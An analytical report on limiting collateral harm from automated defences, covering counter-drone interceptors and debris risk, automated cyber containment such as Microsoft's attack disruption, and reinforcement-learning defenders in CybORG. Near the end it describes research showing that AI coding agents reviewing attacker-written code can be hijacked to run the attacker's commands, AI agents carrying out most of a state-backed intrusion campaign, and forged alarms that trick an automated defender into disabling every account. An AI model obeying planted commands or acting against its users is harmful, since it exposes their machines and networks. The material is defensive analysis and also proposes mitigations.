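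Most of the public performance figures for the DroneHunter come from its maker. Fortem claims more than 4,500 captures and says that only 15% of targets evade the first shot. It doesn't say how many attempts the captures took or how many of the targets were trying to escape. If a second shot had the same odds, about 2% of targets would evade both, but a drone fast enough to dodge one net will probably dodge another. The Army tested the system at Yuma in March and August of the same year against drones of up to 9.1 kilograms. A Fortem executive told Cowan that the second test had a higher performance rate, but Cowan's article, *Fortem Technologies eyes further improvements to DroneHunter C-UAV system*, gives neither rate.

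The other main purchase is the Bumblebee V2, a four-rotor drone that rams its target. *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality* (Scher, 2026) describes a $5.2 million agreement of January 30, 2026 with Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A three-year contract worth up to $500 million followed in May, covering the Bumblebee and two other drones. By July 8 the military had placed no orders under that contract and was still deciding whether the Bumblebee should move to the next stage of testing, according to *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026).

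Reporters saw the interceptor fly that week at Fort Benning in Georgia. Janes' *Special Report* (2026) describes successful hits, a handful of near misses before a hit, and one case in which the Bumblebee locked onto a low-flying drone and then lost it. An operator said the software has trouble picking out a drone against trees and does better against blue sky. The task force's senior enlisted adviser saw "marked improvement" but said the technology was "definitely not there yet".

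The only hit rate available is from the war in Ukraine. InternetUA's *США випробували на кордоні з Мексикою дрони-перехоплювачі, перевірені в Україні* (2026) cites a New York Times report of more than 70% direct hits. InternetUA took the figure from another news site, and it may cover earlier versions of the Bumblebee drone. The same article reports that the U.S. military tested the Bumblebee again at Yuma in September, in an exercise on low-collateral defense of the southern border, but does not say whether the military will deploy the drone there.

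Officials have made stronger claims about safety on the ground. *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense* (Scher, 2026) states that the Bumblebee lets commanders protect bases "without risking lives or property on the ground". That can't be literally true over a populated area. The Army's February announcement of the first Bumblebee agreement said that the collision disables both aircraft, and although Janes saw some interceptors hit their targets and fly back, the targets fell. The government doesn't appear to have published a figure for the ground risk of either interceptor. Other agencies may know more, because the task force now shares its standardized test data with the military services and its partner agencies (Scher, 2026, *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*).

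### Estimating the danger from debris

Without official figures, a rough calculation can still show which factors matter. Suppose a Bumblebee rams a small drone 100 meters (about 330 feet) above the ground, and both aircraft fall. Small drones usually fly at 100 to 500 feet, according to the handbook. Suppose also that each aircraft weighs 9 kilograms, which is close to the Bumblebee's reported maximum and to the weight of the heaviest targets in the DroneHunter tests.

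Ignoring air resistance, the wrecks fall for about 4.5 seconds and land at 44 meters per second with 8,800 joules each. That is more than 250 times the FAA's 34 joules, so the estimate counts any direct hit as a serious injury. The target is flying at 45 miles an hour (about 20 meters per second) when the collision happens, which is the top of the handbook's usual range. A wreck could therefore travel up to 90 meters sideways, which gives a fall area of about 25,000 square meters. The estimate assumes that each wreck endangers anyone standing in a 2-square-meter patch of that area, that people are spread evenly across it, that one in ten is outdoors and that roofs protect everyone else.

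In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometer, about 127 people are inside the fall area and 13 of them are outdoors. Each of those 13 has a chance of about 1 in 6,400 of being under one of the wrecks. Together that makes about 1 in 500 for each interception. The general formula is

expected injuries = number of wrecks × area each one endangers × people outdoors per unit of area

| Place | People outdoors per km² | Expected serious injuries per interception |
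|---|---|---|
| Open country, 5 residents per km² | 0.5 | 0.000002 (1 in 500,000) |
| City, 5,000 residents per km² | 500 | 0.002 (1 in 500) |
| Outdoor crowd, one person per 2 m² | 500,000 | 2 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the fall area because a higher interception spreads the wreckage over more ground but also over more people, and the two effects cancel out. Distance from the crowd affects the risk far more than height does. The risk also adds up with repeated use, and 100 interceptions over the city would carry about an 18% chance of injuring at least one person.

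A net does much better. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the target falls in one tow out of 20, the risk in a city would be about 1 in 20,000. The drone's cargo could matter more than any of this. If the target carried a bomb that went off on landing and injured everyone outdoors within 5 meters, the expected number of injuries would rise to about 0.04, or 1 in 25. The estimate also leaves out battery fires, car crashes and wreckage that breaks through a roof, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

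Even so, it helps in deciding whether to fire. Suppose an armed drone would injure one person on average, and a drone that is only filming would injure no one. Counting only injuries from debris, ramming the drone over the city prevents more harm than it causes if there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that the drone is armed. Over the crowd, the debris would injure two people, so ramming would cause more harm than it prevents even if the defender were certain the drone was armed.

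### Deciding not to fire

Israel's Iron Dome makes a similar comparison automatically. Its radar tracks a rocket soon after launch, and a computer predicts where it will land. The system launches an interceptor if the rocket is heading for a town or a protected site, and normally lets it fall if it is heading for open ground. Letting it fall saves an interceptor and avoids dropping debris from an interception on people under the rocket's path.

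This restraint can apply to most of an attack. By the Israeli military's count, Gaza's armed groups fired 1,506 rockets in the fighting of November 2012. Of these, 875 fell in open areas, 421 were shot down, 58 landed in built-up areas and 152 failed at launch. Some outside physicists, notably Theodore Postol of MIT, have disputed the interception figure. Their objection concerns what happened when Iron Dome fired, so it doesn't undermine the case for ignoring rockets bound for empty fields.

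The rule depends on the map. If the map leaves out a village, the system can predict correctly where a rocket will land and still make the wrong decision. Israeli rights groups complained that the system treated Bedouin villages in the Negev desert, many of which the state doesn't officially recognize, as open ground. In July 2014 a rocket killed a man in a Bedouin community near Dimona.

Iron Dome's method also needs a target with a predictable path. An unguided rocket follows a curve set by gravity and air resistance, but a drone can turn at any moment, so its current position is a poor guide to where it will strike. A counter-drone system could instead predict where debris from an interception would land and hold fire until the target is over a field or a car park. But a drone at 45 miles an hour gets 200 meters closer every ten seconds, and a defender that waits for the ideal spot may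 have no time for a second attempt.

### When the target was a friend

The debris estimate assumes that the defender has identified the target correctly. If a radar track could only be an airliner with 150 people aboard or an attack that would injure one person, the defender would need to be more than 99% sure it was an attack before firing. Using a more precise interceptor would do little to lower that threshold.

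American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23 one of them destroyed a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On April 2 Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The jet's electronic identification had probably failed, and the battery was working without its usual communications link. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

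A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With that many flights, even a system that mistook only one in 10,000 for a missile would have fired on about four friendly aircraft. The panel also found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it.

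The cases of 2025 and 2026 killed nobody, but they disrupted civil aviation. In February 2026, US border officers fired an anti-drone laser, on loan from the Pentagon, at an apparent party balloon. They hadn't coordinated with the FAA, sources told the Associated Press. On the night of February 10, the FAA ordered the airspace around El Paso closed for ten days but reopened it within hours, as NPR (2026) reported. Airlines canceled flights in the city of nearly 700,000 people. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) says that the laser brought down Mylar balloons, while the Associated Press says that it hit no target. Either way, the reported harm to travelers came from uncertainty about the beam.

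On February 25, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, also in Texas. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which had launched it without telling the military task force on the border. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time the closure didn't affect commercial flights.

The government then tested an Army laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on March 7 and 8. Testers fired it for several seconds at part of a retired Boeing 767, and officials reported no damage to civilian aircraft. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to show that an automatic shut-off would stop the laser from firing. The laser once shut down unexpectedly because it had picked up the signal of an unrelated plane approaching Albuquerque. In April the FAA (2026) concluded that the system does not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft" and signed a safety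 agreement with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's task force declined to release the text.

The shut-off is a safeguard only for aircraft that broadcast their positions, as airliners do, so it wouldn't have protected the balloons. A phone call might have prevented the loss of the border agency's drone.

Radio equipment has also caused trouble. In early March 2025, airliners approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received false warnings of imminent collisions. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote in a letter that pilots had received ten incorrect instructions and abandoned three landings. They added that the FAA had traced the warnings to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had switched on nearby. The FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range and with filters, and found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits.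 The approval set a written limit on collateral effects, but nothing enforced it when the system was switched on.

Some of the story remains in dispute. Senator Ted Cruz said the Navy had been using the same band as the collision-warning system despite an FAA warning, and the FAA's acting head confirmed his account, according to FlightGlobal. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The lawmakers also had to ask whether the equipment was meant to detect drones or stop them. Still, the incident complicates the idea that non-kinetic defenses are the safe kind, an assumption behind the Pentagon's decision to exempt some of them from its review of autonomous weapons.

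### What restraint costs

The gentler effectors have the most trouble with fast drones. According to the handbook, small drones fly at 20 to 45 miles an hour and medium ones, such as the Iranian Shahed-136, at 70 to 140. *Fast-flying Shahed drones spur new class of interceptors* (Williams, 2026) reports that newer Shaheds fly faster still and that the drone company Powerus wants to build rocket- or jet-powered interceptors to catch them. For longer range, the US Army is paying L3Harris up to $60 million over three years to develop a maneuverable interceptor missile (Singsit, 2026, *L3Harris wins $60m US Army contract for counter-drone interceptor*). At higher speeds, an interceptor that misses and any falling debris carry more energy. A 9-kilogram interceptor has 16 times as much kinetic energy at 80 meters per second as at 20.

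Swarms are a harder problem because a net or a collision stops one drone at a time. U.S. Army's *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration* describes a June 2024 test at Yuma, the Army's most demanding up to that point, in which it sent more than 40 target drones toward a defended area. Unmanned Airspace's *Fortem completes autonomous drone swarm intercept* relays Fortem's report that five DroneHunters captured five attackers without human involvement. If 40 interceptors each took one shot at a different drone in a swarm of 40, Fortem's 85% success rate would leave about 6 attackers flying, and the 70% rate reported from Ukraine would leave 12. Fortem says crews can reload a DroneHunter in under three minutes, but a drone flying at 45 miles an hour covers 3.6 kilometers in three minutes. A microwave weapon would handle a large swarm better, but the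 whole swarm would fall on anyone underneath.

Interceptors designed to do less harm are mostly cheaper, at least against small drones at short range. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, while common estimates for a Shahed run from $20,000 to $50,000. Lawrence (2026) notes in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* that cheap drones are draining the US military's stock of expensive interceptors abroad. Reloadable nets and small ramming drones should cost far less per shot, although the military has declined to give the Bumblebee's unit price. If 70% of interceptors hit and every one launched were lost, stopping each drone would use up about 1.4 interceptors.

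The usual answer to these weaknesses is a layered defense, in which defenders try nets, rammers and jammers first and use guns or missiles on whatever gets through. But by the time the first layer has failed, the drone is closer to the people it threatens, and defenders have to fire over their heads. An attacker can deliberately cause this by sending a fast drone with no radio link, which would leave the defender to choose between a dangerous shot and no shot. Low-collateral interceptors therefore need to engage drones far from the crowd, which requires sensors that detect them well beyond the fence. Ross also argues for such sensors, because they give operators more time to decide.

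## Automated cyber responses that keep services running

A cyber defense system usually has more actions to choose from than a counter-drone system, and an administrator can reverse most of them. But the harm they cause is harder to predict. An engineer can map the area where a drone's wreckage could fall, whereas the people who run a cyber defense system often don't know whose work depends on a server it disconnects.

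### From watching to shutting down

The table lists seven response actions, roughly in order of how much they disrupt.

| Response action | Who loses service | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Nobody, but the attack continues | Nothing to undo |
| Require a new login | One user for a minute, or a program that can't answer a login prompt | The user logs in |
| Block one connection | Whoever uses it, or many people if they share an address | Remove the rule |
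| Suspend an account | One person, or every program that runs under the account | Re-enable it, if an administrator can still log in |
| Isolate a machine | Its user, or everyone who depends on the server | Reconnect it and repair any interrupted work |
| Restore a machine from a clean copy | The same people, often for hours | Often impossible, because newer data is gone |
| Shut down a network segment | Everyone in that part of the network and everyone who relies on it | Reconnect it, then restart services in the right order |

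Restoring a machine from a clean copy disrupts fewer people than shutting down a network segment, but it is harder to reverse. It erases any work saved since the copy was made, along with evidence about the intruder, unless someone copies the disk first. Isolating the machine preserves both the work and the evidence. In CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the consultant Robert Enderle points out that isolating a computer over the network leaves it running, so investigators can still examine its memory.

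The order also depends on the target. Suspending a salesperson's account stops one person from working, but suspending the account that runs the nightly backups stops backups for the whole company, and people may not notice until they need one.

Defenders can often stop an attack in any of several ways. *Toward an Intent-Based and ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) gives the example of an attack on a computer's login software that any one of four techniques could defeat. Its scheme treats ending a process and rebooting the machine as equivalent ways to break an attack, but a reboot interrupts everyone using the machine. Either works less well if the attacker has planted something that survives it.

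### Weighing the response against the attack

Cost-sensitive intrusion response compares the damage an attack would do with the harm of responding to it. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) presented an early version. It gives each kind of attack a damage score and a response score. An intruder who logs in as an ordinary user and then takes full control of the machine scores 100 for damage and 40 for response, while a quick scan scores 2 and 5. Both scores are multiplied by the importance of the machine, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. If the response score is higher than the damage score, the system only logs the event, so it never acts against a quick scan.

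Multiplying both scores by the same number means, oddly, that the machine's importance never affects whether to act. A takeover scores 500 and 200 on a firewall and 100 and 40 on a workstation, so the comparison comes out the same way on both.

The response score mostly reflected the response's complexity, not how many people it would disrupt. Lee and colleagues covered disruption with a separate penalty for false alarms. They suggested setting it as high as the damage from a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, because a legitimate user loses access either way. If the response to the takeover prevents all the damage, the threshold formula (K + C) / (B + C) has B = 100, K = 40 and C = 30. The defender should then act only when the alarm is at least 54% likely to be right.

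In 2002, most intrusion response systems paired each type of alarm with a fixed action. Toth and Kruegel, at the Technical University of Vienna, found this too inflexible. Their model, published that year, represented a network's users, services and firewall rules and the dependencies among them, so that a program could calculate which services each response would degrade and choose the least harmful response. In *A Cost-Sensitive Model for Preemptive Intrusion Response Systems* (2007), Stakhanova, Basu and Wong described a system that could respond before an intrusion was complete if waiting would do more harm than responding. It also adjusted later choices according to whether earlier responses had worked.

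A defender that combines these ideas first estimates how much damage an action would prevent. This is the probability p that the alarm is right, times the damage D that the attack would do if left alone, times the share s of that damage that the action stops. It then uses the map to find every service that the action would interrupt, and adds up the value v of each service per hour, times the fraction q of the service lost, times the hours h that the interruption lasts. The difference is the net benefit:

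net benefit = p · D · s − Σ v · q · h

Suppose a small clinic keeps patient records on two database servers, A and B, either of which can do the job alone. Online booking needs the records. Records, booking and payroll all need the login server, which checks employees' passwords. The clinic loses 50 units for each hour without records, 20 for each hour without booking and 5 for each hour without payroll.

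The defender raises an alarm about one machine. The alarm is 40% likely to be right, and the attack would do 1,000 units of damage. Isolating the machine for four hours would stop 95% of that, preventing 380 units of damage on average. Suspending the account that the intruder seems to be using would stop 70%, preventing 280 units on average, but it would disrupt only one employee, causing 10 units of harm. Suspending the account therefore has a net benefit of 270 units.

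| Machine under suspicion | Cost of isolating it | Net benefit of isolating | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database server A, with B running | 0 | 380 | Isolate |
| Database server A, with B down for maintenance | 280 | 100 | Suspend the account |
| Login server | 300 | 80 | Suspend the account |
| Database server A, with B running, but the blood-testing machine can only use A | 400 | −20 | Suspend the account |

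The second row shows that the map has to be up to date as well as complete. In the last row, an hour without blood tests counts as 100 units. If nobody had recorded that the blood-testing machine needs server A, the calculation would still give 380, and the defender would choose isolation, leaving the clinic worse off than if it had done nothing.

Recent designs build on the same comparison. *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) links response playbooks, the written procedures for handling an incident, to a dependency model that shows their effect on operations. *AgentSOC* (2026), which uses language models, ranks containment options by urgency, tolerance for downtime, likely effectiveness and business impact. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) penalizes downtime and intrusion on every machine at every time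 step, so a long outage adds a larger penalty than a short one. Fixed responses to specific alarms remain in use alongside these methods. In *BlueSTAR* (2026), simple detectors each trigger a set action, such as ending a session, in response to a single unambiguous event, and a language model then evaluates what further actions to add.

*SoK* (2026), a review of the factors that influence incident response, cites a finding that responders usually act on technical considerations alone, although they accept that they should consider the effect on operations. Models that include a response cost may hold it constant. *From Reconnaissance to Response* lists the fixed containment cost in its casino simulation as a limitation. If isolation cost twice as much on a holiday weekend, the threshold for acting would double.

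Sometimes it is best not to respond to an attack, even when every alarm is right. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, shows that constant countermeasures can cost more in total than occasional break-ins. Suppose 200 attacks a month get past their first step, and one in 1,000 of those would go on to succeed and cost 500 units. Ignoring them all would cost 100 units a month on average, while responding to them all at 2 units each would cost 400. The owner would do better to wait and restore a machine after the rare successful attack.

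Cost estimates also can't help if the defender misreads the situation. In a hypothetical case from *SecODD* (2026), a defender sees a program renaming large numbers of files on an important server, as ransomware does. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account that runs its software. But the program is carrying out an approved data migration, and the defender's response cuts customers off from a service. Proposed remedies include reducing the defender's authority whenever it has no information about planned changes, and suspending that authority after repeated mistakes on the same class of critical machine.

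*SecODD* also suggests requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment. In the earlier base-rate example, only 9% of the detector's alarms were correct. If two such detectors had to agree and their errors were independent, about 91% of their joint alarms would be correct, and they would still catch 98% of attacks. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Like ransomware, a migration renames and rewrites files, so it could easily set off two detectors that both watch file activity.

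### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's Defender security products include a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from computers, email, user accounts and cloud services into one incident, identifies the accounts and machines that the attacker controls, and contains them during the attack. It can disable an account, stop an account from reaching protected machines, or block traffic to and from a suspicious device. In May 2026 Microsoft began previewing full isolation of a computer.

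Microsoft reports that it keeps confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data. It uses "confidence" to mean precision, the share of detections that are correct. The figure is Microsoft's own, and its overview doesn't give the number of actions behind it. If the system contained 10,000 accounts and machines in a month at 99% precision, 100 of those containments would be mistakes. Such precision is hard to achieve when attacks are rare. If one event in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 99% of attacks, it can wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000.

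Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses or how much harm each mistake does. An average over all customers can also hide a much higher error rate for a customer with an unusual network. The figure doesn't cover Defender's ordinary antivirus rules, such as the one that deleted DigiCert's certificates.

To reach this precision, Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode and then releases them gradually. It uses narrower blocks on critical machines, and the security team can undo any automatic action. Isolation also expires by itself. Without a time limit, a mistaken isolation on a Friday evening might last 60 hours, until someone arrived on Monday. A four-hour limit would remove more than 90% of that disruption, but a real intruder would also regain the connection after four hours if nobody had checked the alarm.

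Customers can exempt accounts and network addresses, and set groups of devices to anything from full automation to no automatic response. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exemptions because they weaken protection. The advice makes sense for ordinary laptops, since an attacker can work undisturbed from an exempt machine. It is less convincing for a server that runs a safety alarm, where a mistaken response could injure someone.

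The system can also block the network addresses of devices that the security team hasn't registered. Microsoft added this capability because intruders use such devices to move through a network. An unregistered device, which by definition isn't on the owner's dependency map, could be a hacker's foothold or a forgotten piece of medical equipment.

A Microsoft case study shows how quickly an automated response can contain an attack. An employee of the direct-selling company QNET opened a malicious file, and Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first detection. Deciding to isolate it took 102 seconds, and carrying out the decision took 26. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the machine. Vendors choose successes for their case studies, so this one doesn't show how the system usually performs.

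### Defensive actions that caused outages

On June 30, 2014, Microsoft took control of 23 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gives fixed names to home computers, cameras and small servers whose network addresses change. Criminals were using some of those names to control infected computers. A federal court in Nevada had approved the seizure at Microsoft's request without hearing from No-IP. Microsoft had identified about 18,400 malicious names and planned to block those while letting all other traffic through.

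The filter didn't work as planned. No-IP said Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the volume, and that about 4 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. By No-IP's count, fewer than 0.5% of the affected names were malicious. Microsoft blamed a technical error and announced the next day that it had restored service, which No-IP disputed. Microsoft gave the domains back within days, and when the two companies settled, it accepted that No-IP hadn't knowingly been involved. People decided to seize the domains, and the target list was fairly precise. The harm came from equipment that couldn't filter that precisely at that scale.

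In August 2003, while the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows, someone released another worm, Welchia. It entered computers through the same flaw without their owners' permission, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Each copy then sent out a stream of test messages to find more computers, and together these messages overwhelmed networks. Welchia slowed the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, disrupted check-in at Air Canada and, that September, interrupted the State Department's visa checks for several hours. The messages from any one copy would hardly have mattered, but nothing limited the total number, and nobody could recall the worm once it was released.

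The much larger CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 was caused by a routine update, not a mistaken response to a suspected attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers new data that its Falcon software uses to detect threats. The data referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, which crashed Windows on what Microsoft estimated were 8.5 million computers. *SecODD* cites the outage only as evidence that security tools can break services.

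Releasing CrowdStrike's update to a small group of customers first probably would have limited the crash, though a better response rule wouldn't have prevented it. The outage also shows a weakness of undo functions. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

### Narrow removals under a court order

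American authorities have also changed software on thousands of other people's computers without causing a known outage. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove web shells, small programs that give hackers remote control, from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange mail servers. The FBI sent each server a command to delete only the web shell, identified by its exact file path. It didn't install patches or look for other malware, so the servers remained vulnerable until their owners acted.

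In December 2023 the FBI removed malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers were using. According to the Justice Department, the FBI had first tested the operation extensively on the same Cisco and Netgear models. The FBI also changed settings to prevent reinfection, and an owner could undo those changes by restarting the router. By January 2025 the FBI had deleted other malware, PlugX, from about 4,258 American computers using a deletion command built into PlugX. The FBI had tested the command and found that it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions.

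These accounts come from the government itself, and most owners learned of the operations only afterward. Judges approved both the FBI operations and Microsoft's No-IP seizure, but the FBI acted on a file or program it could identify exactly and didn't have to route unaffected people's traffic through its own equipment.

This care took time. In September 2023, the security company Sekoia took over the address that infected computers used to contact PlugX's operators, but the FBI didn't get its first warrant to remove the malware until August 2024. The method suits malware that has been dormant on computers for years, but it is too slow to stop an intruder who will begin encrypting files in ten minutes.

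### Why defenders want speed

Attackers are now automating their own work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code program against about 30 organizations, with AI agents carrying out 80–90% of the operation. On November 30, 2026, CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a public alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, which names five AI-driven attack tools and reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

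According to the alert, these tools attack the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, but faster and against more organizations at once. The speed and scale make a slow response more damaging. Because the weaknesses and techniques are the same, old precautions such as patching still work, and they don't require a defender to guess who is hostile. Dividing a network into segments slows the intruder and reduces the number of people that any one shutdown affects.

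CISA advises organizations to designate people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. It does not tell them to hand containment over to machines. Much of the delay in a response comes from finding out who may order a shutdown and what it would break, and an organization can settle both in advance.

Some of the security executives quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) want more automation. One of them, Roy Katmor, argues that companies can't counter autonomous attacks just by hiring more people, and calls for standards on automated containment. Another, Harry Thomas, describes the person at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Automation would spare that person the decision, but whoever configured the defensive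 system would need to have made it in advance.

A reasonable compromise is to let the system take mild, reversible actions immediately and leave severe ones to a person. But blocking one connection won't stop an attacker who can switch to another in seconds. For those cases, an owner might let the system isolate ordinary workstations automatically, but not servers that many people share. Microsoft's automatic isolation covers only workstations so far.

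### Forged alarms and hijacked defenders

Attackers who know what triggers an automatic response can also trigger it on purpose and make the defender cause an outage. For example, an attacker can send hostile traffic with a forged return address that belongs to a customer or supplier. A defender that automatically blocks the apparent sender then cuts off that customer or supplier.

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the security training organization SANS Institute, tested this idea on the attack disruption feature in Microsoft Defender. Enriquez built a small company network with 18 accounts and imitated an intruder's behavior across several of them until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local administrator's, which left the network's central account system inaccessible. Microsoft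 declined to comment on the paper to CSO Online but said customers should keep the feature on and exempt particular accounts or devices where necessary.

One test on a small network can't show how easily an attacker could do this to a large company, but it does show why high precision isn't enough. The behavior that set off the defender looked like an attack, so Microsoft's measure might well count the detections as correct. The harm came from 18 actions combined, each of which might have been reasonable alone. One of them affected the administrator's account, which someone would need to reverse the others.

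Limiting the total number of accounts Defender can disable would help. If it could disable at most three an hour without a person's approval, the test would have left 15 accounts working after the first round, but a real intruder with four stolen accounts would have kept one. Exempting an emergency administrator account would protect the undo function. But attackers would try especially hard to steal that account, so its owner would have to guard it by other means.

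Even a correct response can cause trouble if people don't recognize it as automated. Enriquez describes an incident from the spring of 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The organization's analysts mistook these changes for signs of an intruder spreading through the network and called in senior security staff before realizing that Defender was responsible. Microsoft now marks such incidents with a banner and a tag.

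When the defender is an AI agent, an attacker may be able to take it over instead of tricking it into a false alarm. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents work by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf on popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. They showed that when a user asks an agent to check unfamiliar open-source code for security problems, a common defensive task, an attacker can use the agent to run the attacker's own commands on the user's machine. The institute concludes that governments should reconsider using such agents for cyber defense, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

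The demonstration is a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. But the weakness is hard to avoid, because a defender has to examine material that attackers wrote. The harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can only write a report might mislead an analyst, while one that can isolate servers and delete accounts could shut down the company. Owners can reduce the danger by running the agent that reads suspicious files in a sealed environment and letting a separate program take the actions. That program accepts only a short list of requests and enforces its own limit on disruption.

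## Training defensive agents with the cost of disruption in the objective

A defender can also use reinforcement learning to learn when to act, instead of following prewritten rules and formulas. How much weight it gives to bystanders then depends on the numbers the designer puts in its reward function.

### A simulated network for practice

Much of this research uses CybORG, the simulator behind a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. In the second competition, CAGE 2, the defender protects a company network of 13 machines: five user machines, three enterprise servers, four machines in an operational section, and the defender's own machine. The attacker starts on a user machine and tries to disrupt the operational server. Firewalls force it to go through an enterprise server first.

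A training episode usually lasts 100 steps. At each step, the defender receives 52 bits of information, four about each machine, and picks one of 145 actions. It can wait, examine a machine, remove a malicious program, set up a decoy service or restore a machine from a clean copy. A scripted attacker also acts at each step, either taking the shortest path to its goal or wandering through the network.

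The defender is usually a neural network that turns the 52 bits into a probability for each action. The most common training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), runs a batch of episodes and compares the score that followed each action with the score it had predicted. It then makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, limiting each change so that one lucky batch can't ruin the strategy. After several hundred thousand steps or more, the designers freeze the network and test it.

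### The price of a restore

CAGE 2 scores each step as follows, with 0 as the best possible result:

score = −0.1 · (compromised user machines − 1) − compromised servers − restores − 10 · disruptions of the operational server

The "− 1" excludes the machine where the attacker always starts. Only the restore term penalizes harm the defender causes. Restoring a machine takes it offline for one step and loses the defender 1 point. A compromised user machine loses 0.1 points per step, so restoring it takes about ten steps to make up the lost point. Restoring a compromised server makes it up after one step. With fewer than ten steps left in the episode, restoring a user machine is worthwhile only if it stops the attacker from getting further.

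The penalty for restoring a machine is the same however many people are using it, and restoring a clean machine by mistake incurs the same penalty as restoring a compromised one. The defender's other actions carry no penalty.

To test how this score affects behavior, Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders on it and another 25 on the sparse score described earlier, which does not penalize restores. In CAGE 2, a step earns its point only if the attacker is also still in the user section.

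| Average per 100-step episode | Standard score | Sparse score |
|---|---|---|
| Restores of user machines | 16 | 63 |
| Restores of enterprise servers | 57 | 3 |
| Restores of the operational server | 12 | 0.4 |
| All restores | 86 | 66 |
| Disruptions of the operational server by the attacker | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The defenders trained on the standard score behaved much as its penalties would suggest. They mostly left user machines alone and repeatedly restored servers, although more people probably depend on a server than on a user machine. They lost about 99 points per episode, about 86 of them from restores. The other defenders, which had no penalty for restores, made fewer of them and concentrated on user machines, which kept the attacker away from the servers.

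The sparse score still wasn't safer overall, because the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often under it as under the standard score. In the worst 5% of results, an average of 3.1 machines were compromised under the sparse score, compared with 2.0 under the standard one. The lower risk that Bates and colleagues report for sparse scores comes mainly from their other, simpler simulator. Even 66 restores in 100 steps would be intolerable in most offices.

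Penalties also can't explain all of the behavior. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary PPO defenders on the standard CAGE 2 score against the same direct attacker, and these defenders lost only 21.5 points per episode. Each restore loses 1 point, so they could have made at most about 21 restores per episode, compared with 86. Training details can evidently change the amount of disruption more than replacing the score does.

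### Choosing better prices

Designers can measure the service that people receive instead of assigning a fixed penalty to each action. This is easier in CAGE 4, a later competition in which simulated users try to reach services while five defenders protect different parts of a larger network. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) used a training score that penalizes the attacker's presence and the unreliability of each service, with double weight on services that run physical equipment. The score has no separate penalty for a restore, which takes five steps in CAGE 4, so the penalty depends on the service that the restore interrupts.

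Their defenders chose only the type of action, and a fixed rule then picked the machine with the strongest or weakest signs of compromise, depending on the action. They acted in 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO defenders, but did about as well on the competition's own score. They lost 2,773 points per episode, while ordinary PPO defenders lost 2,825 and doing nothing lost 6,650. The new training score alone doesn't explain these results, because defenders trained on it without the targeting rule lost 6,300 points, and they restored machines and blocked traffic more often than ordinary PPO defenders.

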